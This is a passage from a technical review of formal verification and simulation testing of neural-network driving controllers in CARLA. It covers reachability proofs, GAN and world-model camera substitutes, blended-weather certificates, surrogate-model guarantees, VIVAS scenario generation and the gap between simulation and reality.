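Here P is the camera, which turns the state of the car into an image, C is the network that turns the image into a command, and f describes how the car moves. The analysis starts with a set of states and calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the car is safe from every state in the starting set for the number of steps calculated.

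The sets can grow even when the car is steering back towards the centre of its lane. Suppose the car starts up to 0.4 metres from the centre, on either side, and the controller halves the error in each step. The true error shrinks to at most 0.2 metres, then 0.1. But a method that calculates the correction separately from the error gives only a range of −0.2 to 0.2 metres for the first correction. It has to allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its bound on the error grows to 0.6 metres and then 0.9. The car in the earlier drift example had only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so the proof fails at the second step.

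Cai, Fan and Bak reduce this growth by treating the camera model, the controller and the car's motion as one network, which preserves the link between error and correction. They also combine several steps before simplifying the result.

### The 2019 racing-car study

The first attempts at such proofs avoided cameras. In 2019, *Case Study*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, analysed a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to steer around right-angled hallway corners. A neural network turned the lidar distances into a steering command. Because the walls were flat and their positions were known, the researchers could write an equation for the distance each lidar ray should measure.

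The car started anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide and drove for seven seconds at up to 2.4 metres per second. The verification tool, Verisig, had to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls. With 21 lidar rays, it succeeded for seven of twelve networks. With 41 rays, it succeeded for one small network on 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range, and the other two were still unfinished after 24 hours. The average piece took more than three hours. Verisig failed with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 in a full scan from the car's lidar.

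The neural network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time. Most of the rest went into the model of the car and its lidar, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks, first with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with them exposed. The table groups the results by how hard the proof was. Verisig divides the starting range into pieces, and it needs smaller pieces when a network reacts strongly to small changes.

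| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Five verified in pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two verified only in pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Networks with a proof did no better than those without one when the reflective surfaces were covered. Two verified networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs when the surfaces were exposed. The proofs were correct for the modelled hallway, but the lidar equations left out reflected rays, which return a reading as if there were no wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner.

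The required piece size was a better predictor of these crashes than whether the proof succeeded. But the five networks in the first row were trained with a different algorithm from the two in the second, which may explain the difference.

### Three ways to replace the camera

Equations can't predict a camera image of an ordinary street the way they can predict lidar rays. To analyse a camera-based controller in a closed loop, researchers therefore replace the camera with something whose output they can calculate.

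#### A bound on the perception error

The first approach leaves the image out of the proof and assumes that a vision network estimates a quantity, such as the distance from the lane centre, with an error below a known limit. In the lane example, suppose the estimate is off by at most 0.2 metres. The controller removes half of the estimated error, so a car that starts a step within 0.4 metres of the centre ends it at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres away. Because this holds at every step, the car stays within the 0.4-metre band for a drive of any length.

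*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) shows how to bound the vision network's error by sampling the possible states densely. The method assumes known, linear equations of motion. It also assumes that images change smoothly with the car's state and that the network's estimate changes smoothly with the image, so the error can't change abruptly between neighbouring samples. The paper illustrates the method in CARLA and on a synthetic example.

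*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) also uses CARLA, with a deep-learning lane detector that supplies the car's sideways position and heading. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) builds on the idea of a perception contract, which is a stated limit on a vision module's errors.

The proof holds only while the lane detector's error stays within the limit, so it no longer applies if the detector mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and is wrong by a metre. The approach also needs a network that outputs a position or a similar estimate, and an end-to-end agent may not produce one.

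#### A generative image model

A generative model can stand in for the camera of an end-to-end controller. Researchers train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on pairs of states and images. The trained network produces an image from a state and a list of latent numbers, which represent differences in lighting, road surface and surroundings. Connecting it to the controller gives a single network that maps states to commands, and verification tools can analyse this combined network.

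*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced this method for a taxiing aircraft, not for CARLA. It proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states, provided that the camera produces only images the GAN can generate. Cai, Fan and Bak later analysed the same kind of aircraft system and found that the older calculation produced a final set of states 175% larger than theirs. They also studied an emergency braking system whose images had 24 times as many values, where their method could prove some starting states safe but the older one couldn't prove any.

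In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to lane keeping in CARLA 0.9.14. They trained the GAN on 20,000 images from several towns, with the car up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre and up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) off the lane's direction. The GAN has ten latent variables and produces greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

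Proving safety for every starting state took too much computing, so they combined proof with sampling. They drew 2,000 starting states at random. For each one, α,β-CROWN tried to prove that the car stays in its lane for a set number of steps, whatever values the latent numbers take. If the tool succeeds for V of N starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that a new starting state is safe is at least

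V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

With 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.03, so the formula would guarantee safety for only 97% of starts even if all 2,000 proofs succeeded. The formula is cautious, since the rule for runs without a failure would give about 99.85% for the same result. The researchers call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it is statistical for the starting state but covers the worst case for the image.

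The guarantee for real images also assumes that, for every state and environment, some latent numbers produce an image within a fixed distance of what the camera would record. Ma and colleagues say this requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator. An image of 8 by 16 pixels can show roughly where the lane is, but a pedestrian 30 metres ahead would be smaller than a pixel.

The researchers also used the GAN while training the controller, which they rewarded for tight bounds as well as good driving. This controller was guaranteed safe from a larger share of starting states than controllers trained with three other methods, with little loss in ordinary driving performance.

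#### A learned world model

The latent numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values are realistic, and the tool has to consider a wide range of them. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, using a world model that produces exactly one image for each state. In training, they gave more weight to pixels that affect the controller and penalised differences between the controller's commands for real and generated images.

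The model was tested on three standard control problems and a braking task in CARLA. In the braking task, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 6 to 6.4 metres per second from a distance of 6 to 8 metres. It must not hit the vehicle, and must be within 3.5 metres of it after two seconds. The controller receives a 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image and outputs a brake command.

This system shows how much the choice of method matters. For each of ten small sets of starting states, the researchers computed an interval that bounds the robustness value of the braking rule. A narrower interval is more likely to lie entirely above or below zero, which settles whether the rule holds. Star sets, in the last row, record how each output depends on the inputs.

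| Method | Average width of the interval | Time per set |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 | 0.1 s |
| Fast linear relaxation | 0.62 | 1.9 s |
| Full CROWN | 0.23 | 98 s |
| Star sets | 0.21 | 149 s |

Because a proof for all starting states takes thousands of such calculations, Geng and colleagues used the fast linear relaxation. They also let brake strength and a constant deceleration vary, bringing the number of varying quantities to four. If the tool couldn't settle a set of states, they split it and tried again. Halving all four ranges at once creates 16 smaller sets, so they usually halved only the range that most affected the controller's commands.

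After 800 seconds, 55.55% of the starting set was still undecided. Halving every range instead left 80.55% undecided. The settled 44.45% includes states from which the tool proved that the car breaks the rule, so the share proved safe is smaller. About 78% of the excess width in the calculated sets came from the image model and the controller, and the rest came from the equations of motion.

In the same braking test, a GAN gave intervals almost four times as wide as the world model's, but the two proofs cover different sets of images. The GAN can represent the same distance in several kinds of light, while the world model has only one image per state, so it can't represent variation in weather or in the other car's appearance. The researchers expect the world model to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

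### How far the proofs are from current agents

The next table compares the racing-car proof with the three CARLA studies that verified a network taking images as input.

| Study | Input to the controller | What varies in the proof | Driving covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | 41 lidar distances | Starting position | 7 seconds |
| Parameshwaran and Wang | 5,120 pixels | 8 latent numbers | Single images |
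| Ma and colleagues | 128 pixels | 10 latent numbers, for each of 2,000 sampled starts | A set number of steps |
| Geng and colleagues | 9,216 pixels | Distance, speed and two braking constants | 2 seconds |

The input has grown from 41 numbers to more than 9,000 since 2019, but this overstates the progress because all 9,216 pixels in the braking study depend on only two numbers, the car's distance and speed. The controllers have grown less, from about 6,900 parameters (the numbers set in training) in the 41-ray network to about 37,000 in the braking controller.

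Tools can handle much larger networks on single images than in a loop. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters in its standard form, and the proofs about it took around a second. In a loop, the tool must analyse the controller and camera model again at every step, and the bounds loosen each time. A ten-second manoeuvre at CARLA's usual 20 steps per second has 200 steps, ten times as many as the braking proof.

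Current agents are far larger. SimLingo's vision-language model, InternVL2-1B, has about a billion parameters, roughly 27,000 times as many as the braking controller. Even the 2017 imitation agent received about 400 times as many values per frame as the controller in the lane-keeping study. A proof about TFv6 would also need models of its lidar and radar that agree with the model of its cameras. None of these studies verified an agent from the Leaderboard or Bench2Drive, and their scenes contain at most one other vehicle, which doesn't move.

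Faster tools alone would not close this gap. Ivanov and colleagues noted that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. Training agents to be easier to verify, as in the lane-keeping study, may therefore help more than waiting for tools that can verify SimLingo as it is. It is unclear whether an agent trained this way could also handle junctions and pedestrians.

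### The objection that the proof concerns a model

These proofs show that a controller is safe when a GAN or a world model supplies its images, but the controller might respond differently to real camera frames. Cai, Fan and Bak write that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, and Geng and colleagues limit their results to the loop that contains the world model.

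One reply is that every formal proof about a physical system concerns a model. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues make this point in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), and add that writing the model can itself expose design faults. Their example is a self-driving car that limited its steering rate at low speed and braked hard when it strayed from its path near an obstacle. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could get stuck stuttering in the middle of a junction. Each part worked as intended, and the analysis traced the problem to the shape of the planned paths.

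That reply justifies using the method to look for faults, because engineers can check in CARLA whether a violation found in the model is real. It is weaker as a defence of a safety claim. The equations of a car's motion have few parameters, which engineers can measure, whereas a learned image model has thousands or more, and its errors may be largest in scenes that were rare in its training data.

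In CARLA, researchers can measure the difference because the simulator can render the actual frame for a given state. In the braking study, the brake command for a generated image differed from the command for the real frame by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances and speeds in the two loops differed by about 4% of their range. These are averages, but a proof requires the largest possible difference. If the brake command were never off by more than 0.1, for example, the tool could widen the range of commands by 0.1 at every step, and the proof would then hold for CARLA's own camera. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical limit on the difference between the two loops as future work.

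## Evidence from agents examined by both simulation and formal analysis

CARLA can render the camera frame for any position of the car, so a proof doesn't have to rely on a learned image generator. Researchers can also run the same agent in the simulator and check whether the car behaves as proved. Three groups have combined simulation and formal analysis. One took the images for its proofs from CARLA, another fitted a small model to CARLA runs and verified that model, and the third used a formal model of traffic to choose which scenes to run in CARLA.

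### Proofs over blended fog, night and low sun

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small end-to-end steering networks at Western Michigan University. Two drove on a highway in Town 4 and two on an arterial road in Town 6. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions (the clear-trained network) and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun (the mixed-trained network). Each network received only a camera image and controlled only the steering. A conventional controller held the car at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph).

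To keep the networks small enough to verify, the researchers trained a larger network to imitate a rule-based driver, then a small one to imitate the larger network. The small networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. With the same number of ReLUs, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so they added capacity by widening the layers.

#### The set of images

For each camera position, CARLA rendered one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The proof covers every blend of the two:

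blended image = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image)

The strength s runs from 0 in the clear image to 1 in fog. A pixel with brightness 0.30 in the clear image and 0.70 in fog has brightness 0.50 at s = 0.5. Because s determines the brightness of every pixel, the verification tool handles one unknown number per position instead of one for each of thousands of pixels.

The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to CARLA's, so images that look alike to a person can still produce different steering. The researchers also rejected a dataset of real streets photographed in good and bad weather, because the paired images came from separate drives and so differed in viewpoint as well as weather. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element.

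#### Deriving the steering limit

The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side. The following steps calculate how large a constant steering error e, in radians, uses up that distance if it lasts for time T. The speed v is 8.94 metres per second and the wheelbase L is 3.005 metres.

1. A small steering error turns the car at a rate of ve/L.
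2. After t seconds, the car therefore points vet/L radians away from the lane's direction.
3. It moves sideways at v times that angle, which adds up to v²T²e / 2L metres after T seconds.
4. Setting this equal to 0.668 metres, with T = 1.85 seconds, gives e = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees.
5. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, or 1.222 radians, so the limit is 0.0147 / 1.222 = 0.0120.

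The reaction horizon of 1.85 seconds represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted this value to the highway laps, using the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane, and reused it on the arterial road.

For each position, the tool CROWN bounds how far the disturbance can move the steering from its value on the clear image. The researchers divide the range of s into 16 pieces to tighten these bounds. They average the bounded changes over the whole lap and compare the average with 0.0120. The strength may differ from one position to the next, so the worst possible average is the average of the worst values at each position.

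#### Driving results and proofs

Each network drove three laps in each condition and failed if the car left its lane. The table omits the clear condition, where the change in steering is zero by definition and the proof always succeeds.

| Road | Network | Condition | Driving result | Largest cross-track error | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear-trained | Fog | Pass | 0.40 m | Certified |
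| Highway | Clear-trained | Night | Fail | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Low sun | Fail | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Fog | Pass | 0.11 m | Certified |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Night | Pass | 0.26 m | Certified |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Low sun | Pass | 0.16 m | Certified |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Fog | Fail | Left the lane | Not certified |
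| Arterial | Clear-trained | Night | Fail | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Low sun | Fail | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Fog | Pass | 0.59 m | Not certified |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Night | Pass | 0.30 m | Not certified |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Low sun | Pass | 0.67 m | Certified |

Formal analysis and simulation agree in 10 of the 12 cases. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formal analysis because the researchers verified the mixed-trained networks only after those networks had driven successfully in all four conditions. Predicting that a network passes only in conditions it trained in would be right in 11 of the 12 cases. The one error would be the clear-trained highway network in fog, where the formal analysis correctly predicted that the network could drive.

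The certificates also don't reflect how well the cars drove. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network was certified in low sun, where its error reached the full 0.67-metre margin, but not at night, where its largest error was 0.30 metres. One reason is that the bound measures how much a disturbance changes the steering, not how well the network steers without one.

#### The two disagreements

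The mixed-trained arterial network drove successfully in fog and at night, but CROWN didn't certify it for either. No single strength of either condition, applied to the whole road, pushed the average past the limit. When the strength varied along the road, the average reached 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These values come from actual combinations of strengths, not from loose bounds, so no sound method could have certified either case.

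These combinations may not all matter on a real road. The camera positions are about 14 metres apart, and the strength at each is independent of its neighbours, so the set includes roads that switch between daylight and night every 14 metres, which is less plausible than patches of fog. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would make the set more realistic, but the tool could then no longer treat each position separately.

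The refusal in fog may still point to a real weakness. Even the larger network that trained this one used 70% to 77% of the available distance in fog. The researchers also trained 16 more mixed-trained arterial networks and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

#### Failures between the tested conditions

For the clear-trained arterial network, the worst disturbance was between the clear image and the full-strength one. The table gives the average steering change as a multiple of the limit, with the same disturbance strength applied to the whole road.

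| Condition | At full strength | At the worst strength | Worst strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

A check at full strength alone would have certified both cases. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths. But the car drove in fog and low sun at full strength, so the network never received the intermediate images. At full strength, its calculated steering was within the limit. The proof and the drive both show that the network is unsafe, but the proof doesn't explain why the car left its lane.

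The low-sun failure on the highway appears to have the same problem, because only a strength that varied along the road exceeded the steering limit there. The limit therefore missed two, and probably three, of the five driving failures under the condition the car drove in.

The intermediate failures are better understood as predictions, because the researchers plan to test them with the network driving but haven't done so yet. They could render each frame twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, and give the network a blend of the two images as it drives.

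#### Weak points of the criterion

The researchers derived the reaction horizon from the highway laps, so the perfect agreement on the highway isn't an independent test. They also chose the lap average based on the highway results, after a test of the single worst frame had rejected networks that drove well. The arterial road is the fairer test, and there the formal analysis and the simulation agree in four of six cases.

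The highway verdicts stay the same when the horizon varies by a factor of 1.7, but some arterial results are more sensitive because the limit depends on the square of the horizon. With a horizon of 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the intermediate fog failure would fall within the limit. With 1.5 seconds, which the researchers cite as a typical driver's reaction time to a surprise, the limit would be 52% higher, and the combinations that reached 1.18 and 1.21 times the original limit would also be acceptable.

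Averaging over a lap lets opposite errors cancel. If a disturbance pushed the steering to the right at three times the limit for half a lap and equally far to the left for the other half, the average would be zero, and the network could be certified even though the car would leave its lane. The researchers argue that brief errors in opposite directions also cancel on the road. That is reasonable over a second or two, but an arterial lap takes about four minutes.

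A blend also differs from a physical image of a milder condition. If full fog lets 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking reach the camera, but only 10% of the light from a distant car, a half-strength blend corresponds to 95% and 55%. Real fog of half the density would let through 95% and 32%, so the blend shows the distant car too clearly. A blend of day and night shows daylight and the glow of the headlamps at once.

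The proof also covers only fixed camera positions. Once the car drifts, its camera records the road from other positions, where the network may steer differently. This could be why cars left the lane at strengths that the calculation had put within the limit, though nobody has tested this.

Ghalan and colleagues emphasise how much a proof covers. The arterial road has 133 camera positions, so testing ten blend strengths at each would give 10^133 combinations, far too many to drive. These combinations don't need to be tested, because the worst average is the average of the worst values at each position. Running the network on ten blend strengths at each position takes only 1,330 images and would give nearly the same answer as the proof. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between those ten, and takes a few minutes of computing per case.

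### Verifying a surrogate model

These proofs require the network's weights and a network small enough to analyse. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) avoided both requirements in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* by verifying a much simpler surrogate model in place of the agent. The agent was LAV, which then ranked third on the CARLA Leaderboard.

They tested five scenarios at two locations each. In every scenario, LAV had to stay at least 0.1 metres from another road user. About a dozen parameters varied, including the other road user's speed, the starting distance and eight weather settings. The method has five steps:

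1. CARLA runs the scenario with many parameter values and records the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the other road user.
2. The researchers train a network with three layers of 100 neurons to predict this distance from the parameters.
3. They add random runs, along with runs at the parameter values where the prediction is highest or lowest, and train the network again.
4. They compare its predictions with CARLA's results and record the largest error, λ.
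5. A verification tool tries to prove that the prediction minus λ is at least 0.1 metres for all parameter values.

#### What the guarantee says

The guarantee depends on how many random runs the researchers use to measure λ. They need at least

K = (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

Here ε is the share of cases in which the error may exceed λ, and η is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. Li and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, so K is 1,582. If the proof in step 5 succeeds, they can state with 99.9% confidence that LAV keeps its distance in at least 99% of cases.

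This kind of result is called probably approximately correct. "Probably" refers to the 99.9% confidence and "approximately" to the 1% of cases that may be exceptions. A total of 688 random runs without a failure would support the same claim without the surrogate, but the surrogate can also show which parameter values are dangerous.

#### Three proofs in ten cases

The next table gives λ and, where the proof failed, a distance predicted by the surrogate that broke the condition in step 5.

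| Scenario | Location 1: λ | Location 1: prediction | Location 2: λ | Location 2: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 6.87 m | 5.49 m | 5.42 m | Proved safe |
| Pedestrian walks ahead | 0.71 m | Proved safe | 4.22 m | Proved safe |
| Car runs a red light | 4.69 m | −5.83 m | 2.99 m | −5.08 m |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses | 2.67 m | −0.60 m | 2.89 m | −1.73 m |
| Car cuts in | 0.40 m | −0.60 m | 0.88 m | 0.08 m |

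A proof can fail even if LAV keeps a safe distance. When the car ahead braked at the first location, the surrogate predicted a safe distance of 5.49 metres, but the proof failed because the surrogate could be wrong by 6.87 metres.

The surrogate predicts some negative distances, but the true distance can't be below zero unless the researchers count overlapping vehicles as a negative distance. If they don't, the surrogate must be wrong by more than λ at these points in both red-light cases and one cut-in case. The guarantee allows this in up to 1% of cases, but the worst prediction may then be an error in the surrogate. Running the same parameter values in CARLA would show whether it is, but the study reports no such check.

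#### Safe and unsafe regions

When a proof fails, Li and colleagues divide the ranges of two parameters into a 20-by-20 grid. For each cell, a solver calculates how far the surrogate's prediction can fall below 0.1 metres, whatever the other parameters are.

In one of the cut-in cases, LAV was safer when the other car was fast and started further away. No combination of the two distance parameters ensured safety, because a slow car could still make the scene unsafe. In the crossing scenario, a greater distance and a faster pedestrian or cyclist made the scene safer. An engineer can use these maps to choose the next tests, but they leave out λ. The "safe" label on a cell is only the surrogate's prediction, and the 99% guarantee doesn't apply to it.

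#### What the guarantee leaves open

The exceptions may all lie in one region. If LAV failed whenever seven particular parameters were in the upper half of their ranges, it would fail in 1 in 128 cases, or 0.8%, and the guarantee would still hold. That region could represent heavy rain at night with a close, fast car. The guarantee also applies only to the sampled distribution, which may not match real traffic.

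The method assumes that the parameters determine the outcome, but CARLA runs vary and LAV sometimes behaved unpredictably. A very large λ led Li and colleagues to discover that LAV occasionally stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 runs in one scenario and 26 of 3,000 in another. They removed these runs and retrained the surrogates, which reduced λ from 13.44 to 0.71 metres in one case. The resulting guarantee covers only drives without such stops.

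Measuring λ also requires runs that the surrogate did not train on, since a network usually makes smaller errors on its training data. Li and colleagues don't state whether they kept the two sets apart.

### VIVAS: scenarios from a model checker

Scenic and VerifAI vary the numbers in a scenario that a person has written. VIVAS, a framework developed with funding from the European Space Agency, also generates the sequence of manoeuvres. Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, first used it with CARLA to test InterFuser.

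#### From an abstract scene to a verdict

The formal part is a simplified model of a highway with three lanes. The ego vehicle stays in the middle lane and two other cars move around it. Each car is a point, time advances in steps of one second, and the ego vehicle always knows where the others are. VIVAS then works in four steps:

1. It divides the area around the ego vehicle into eight cells and describes a scene by the cells that the two cars occupy, first at one moment and then at a later one.
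2. It gives a model checker the claim that this sequence can never happen. The model checker looks for a counterexample, which is a series of movements that produces the sequence without a collision.
3. VIVAS translates these movements into instructions for the two cars in CARLA. The agent under test drives the ego vehicle.
4. A monitor checks whether the intended sequence occurred and whether the agent hit a car in front of it.

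The monitor's two checks have four possible outcomes. If the sequence occurred, the run is a valid pass or a valid failure. If it didn't, a drive without a collision doesn't count towards coverage, and a collision is a failure in an unplanned scene.

#### How much the scenarios cover

Placing two cars in eight cells at two moments gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences. The researchers selected 144 of them, partly by leaving out mirror images. The model checker found a way to produce all 144, so coverage was complete in the abstract model, but it was incomplete in CARLA.

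Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta later tested four agents from Leaderboard 1.0 in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They ran each sequence in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions, for 1,728 runs per agent.

| Agent | Sequences reproduced at least once (of 144) | Runs that reproduced the sequence | Runs with a front collision | Runs with both | Runs that didn't reach the goal |
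|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 81 | 229 |
| TransFuser++ | 86 | 610 | 228 | 85 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 18 | 743 |

TCP had by far the fewest collisions because it stopped whenever another car came alongside. A monitor that checked only for collisions would have rated it the best of the four agents, even though it failed to reach its goal in 59% of runs.

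Coverage fell in CARLA mainly because the abstract model was too simple. The model assumed a maximum acceleration of 5.6 m/s² and maximum braking of 4.6 m/s², but some CARLA cars reached 12 m/s² and 15 m/s², respectively. Cars other than the ego vehicle followed fixed instructions and couldn't adjust when it drove slightly faster or slower than expected. The agents also lowered coverage, since LAV changed lanes unpredictably at the start of runs.

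InterFuser reproduced 81 sequences in the 2023 study and 90 in the later one. The later study used cells that adapt to the ego vehicle's braking distance, but it also ran each sequence 12 times instead of three. In clear weather at noon, with all cars starting level, InterFuser reproduced 73 sequences in both studies. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the additional attempts.

Most collisions happened in runs that didn't reproduce the intended sequence, so the coverage figures describe only a minority of the failures. The collisions in those runs still matter, and a collision can prevent the second arrangement of cars from occurring.

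In one valid failure, a car merged ahead of InterFuser from the left while another cut in closely from the right. InterFuser kept accelerating after the second car had entered its lane. The collision occurred in rain at night but not in the other three weather conditions. But each combination of sequence, weather and starting position ran only once, so run-to-run variation could also explain the difference.

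#### Tracing a collision to a component

A collision doesn't show which part of the agent failed. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta therefore gave each part a contract, a formal statement of what that part must do. The perception system of the agent, InterFuser, had to place other cars in the correct lane and estimate their distance to within 2 metres. Its control software had to brake whenever a reported car was too close. Other contracts described how the agent's surroundings behave.

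A model checker first proved that no collision can happen if every part of the system fulfils its contract. The proof took only a few seconds because it covers the contracts and not InterFuser's networks. The researchers then checked the contracts against 288 CARLA runs.

InterFuser had 62 collisions. Just before impact, its perception violated its contract in 58 cases and its control software violated its own in 52. In 45 cases, the software failed to brake even though InterFuser's own estimate showed too little free distance ahead. Fixing only the perception network would not correct that fault.

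The proof had ruled out collisions when all of InterFuser's parts fulfilled their contracts, but three such collisions were recorded in simulation. Comparing the two results exposed an error in the researchers' definition of a collision. The monitor had recorded a front collision when another car struck the ego vehicle from behind and dragged it along.

The same study raises doubts about how many collisions were InterFuser's fault. The researchers calculated that InterFuser could have stopped in time in only one of the 62 cases once the danger had begun. But they assumed braking of 4.6 m/s², at which a car travelling at 5 metres per second needs 2.7 metres to stop. At 15 m/s², it needs only 0.8 metres, so more of the collisions may have been avoidable. Not braking in such a situation is a fault either way, but the table counts collisions whether or not InterFuser could have avoided them.

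### What a pass or a failure means

Of the three studies, only the one with blended images analyses the driving network itself. The other two treat the agent largely as a black box, so their methods could also apply to much larger agents such as TFv6.

| | Blended images | Verified surrogate | VIVAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every blend strength at fixed camera positions | All parameter values in the surrogate, with up to 1% exceptions for the agent | 144 sequences of two cars' positions, as far as CARLA reproduces them |
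| What it assumes | The average steering change predicts whether the car leaves its lane | λ comes from enough random runs, and the sampled cases resemble those of interest | The simple traffic model is close enough to CARLA |
| What it costs | A few minutes of computing per case, plus training a small network | At least 1,582 runs per case for the chosen guarantee | 1,728 runs per agent, at 5 to 10 minutes each |
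| What a failure means | Some mix of strengths exceeds the limit, or the bound is too loose | The agent may be unsafe, or the surrogate may be inaccurate | The agent had a collision in CARLA, which may have been unavoidable |
| What a pass means | The average steering change stays within the limit for every blend, but the car may still leave its lane | With 99.9% confidence, the agent keeps its distance in at least 99% of cases | The agent had no front collision in that run |

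## Whether results from CARLA hold outside it

All the CARLA results described so far concern simulated cars, and a real car can behave differently. If an agent passes in simulation but fails on the road, its developers will have false confidence in it. A simulated failure can also be a false alarm that never happens on the road, which sends engineers looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

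*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, which researchers call the reality gap. CARLA was the most common simulator, used in 45 of the studies. Only eight of the 235 tested a complete end-to-end driving system, so there is little direct evidence about agents like TFv6 or SimLingo. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their Fail2Drive results carry over directly to real roads.

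### Where simulation and reality differ

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small robot car with a copy of it in a simulator built on the Unity game engine. Its numbers illustrate the kinds of error to expect but don't measure CARLA's accuracy.

The structural similarity between simulated and real camera images of obstacles was only 0.21, where 1 means identical. The simulated depth sensor, which works much like a lidar, was off by about 10 centimetres on average, and its largest error in a scan averaged about a metre. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car turned left with a radius of about 1 metre, compared with 1.8 metres for the real car. Right turns matched much better, probably because the developers had tuned the simulated car on them.

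CARLA has unrealistic vehicle dynamics. In the VIVAS experiments, some cars braked at 15 m/s², whereas ordinary tyres on dry asphalt allow roughly 10 m/s². At 15 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 6.4 metres, but at 8 m/s² it needs 12.1 metres. An agent that starts braking 10 metres from a pedestrian would therefore pass the test in the simulator but hit the pedestrian in a real car that brakes at 8 m/s².

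Other road users can also behave unrealistically, like the Leaderboard car that Li and colleagues found driving at 198 km/h. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that tries to avoid this by rebuilding 15 real junctions in CARLA and drawing its 800 traffic scenarios from 100 hours of video, recorded by sensors mounted high above the road. But recordings show only how people reacted to the vehicles that were there. If the agent brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the video can't show how a cyclist behind it would have reacted.

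Even realistic situations can occur too often or too rarely in simulation. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's comparison, cars moved out from behind others at junctions about 27 times as often in real scenes as in random CARLA traffic. A failure rate measured in that traffic would therefore give such situations far too little weight.

A measured difference between CARLA and the real world doesn't necessarily change whether an agent passes a test. More realistic images may not change how the agent drives, but a tiny delay can determine whether it brakes in time. Only three of the 235 studies in the 2026 review measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together.

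### The same driving system in simulation and on a physical car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco also checked whether their simulator predicted failures of the real car. They tested a camera-based end-to-end network and a modular system that detected obstacles with the depth sensor. Each system drove an easy course, a hard course with obstacles on and just after a bend, and a course in a different room. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane counted as a failure.

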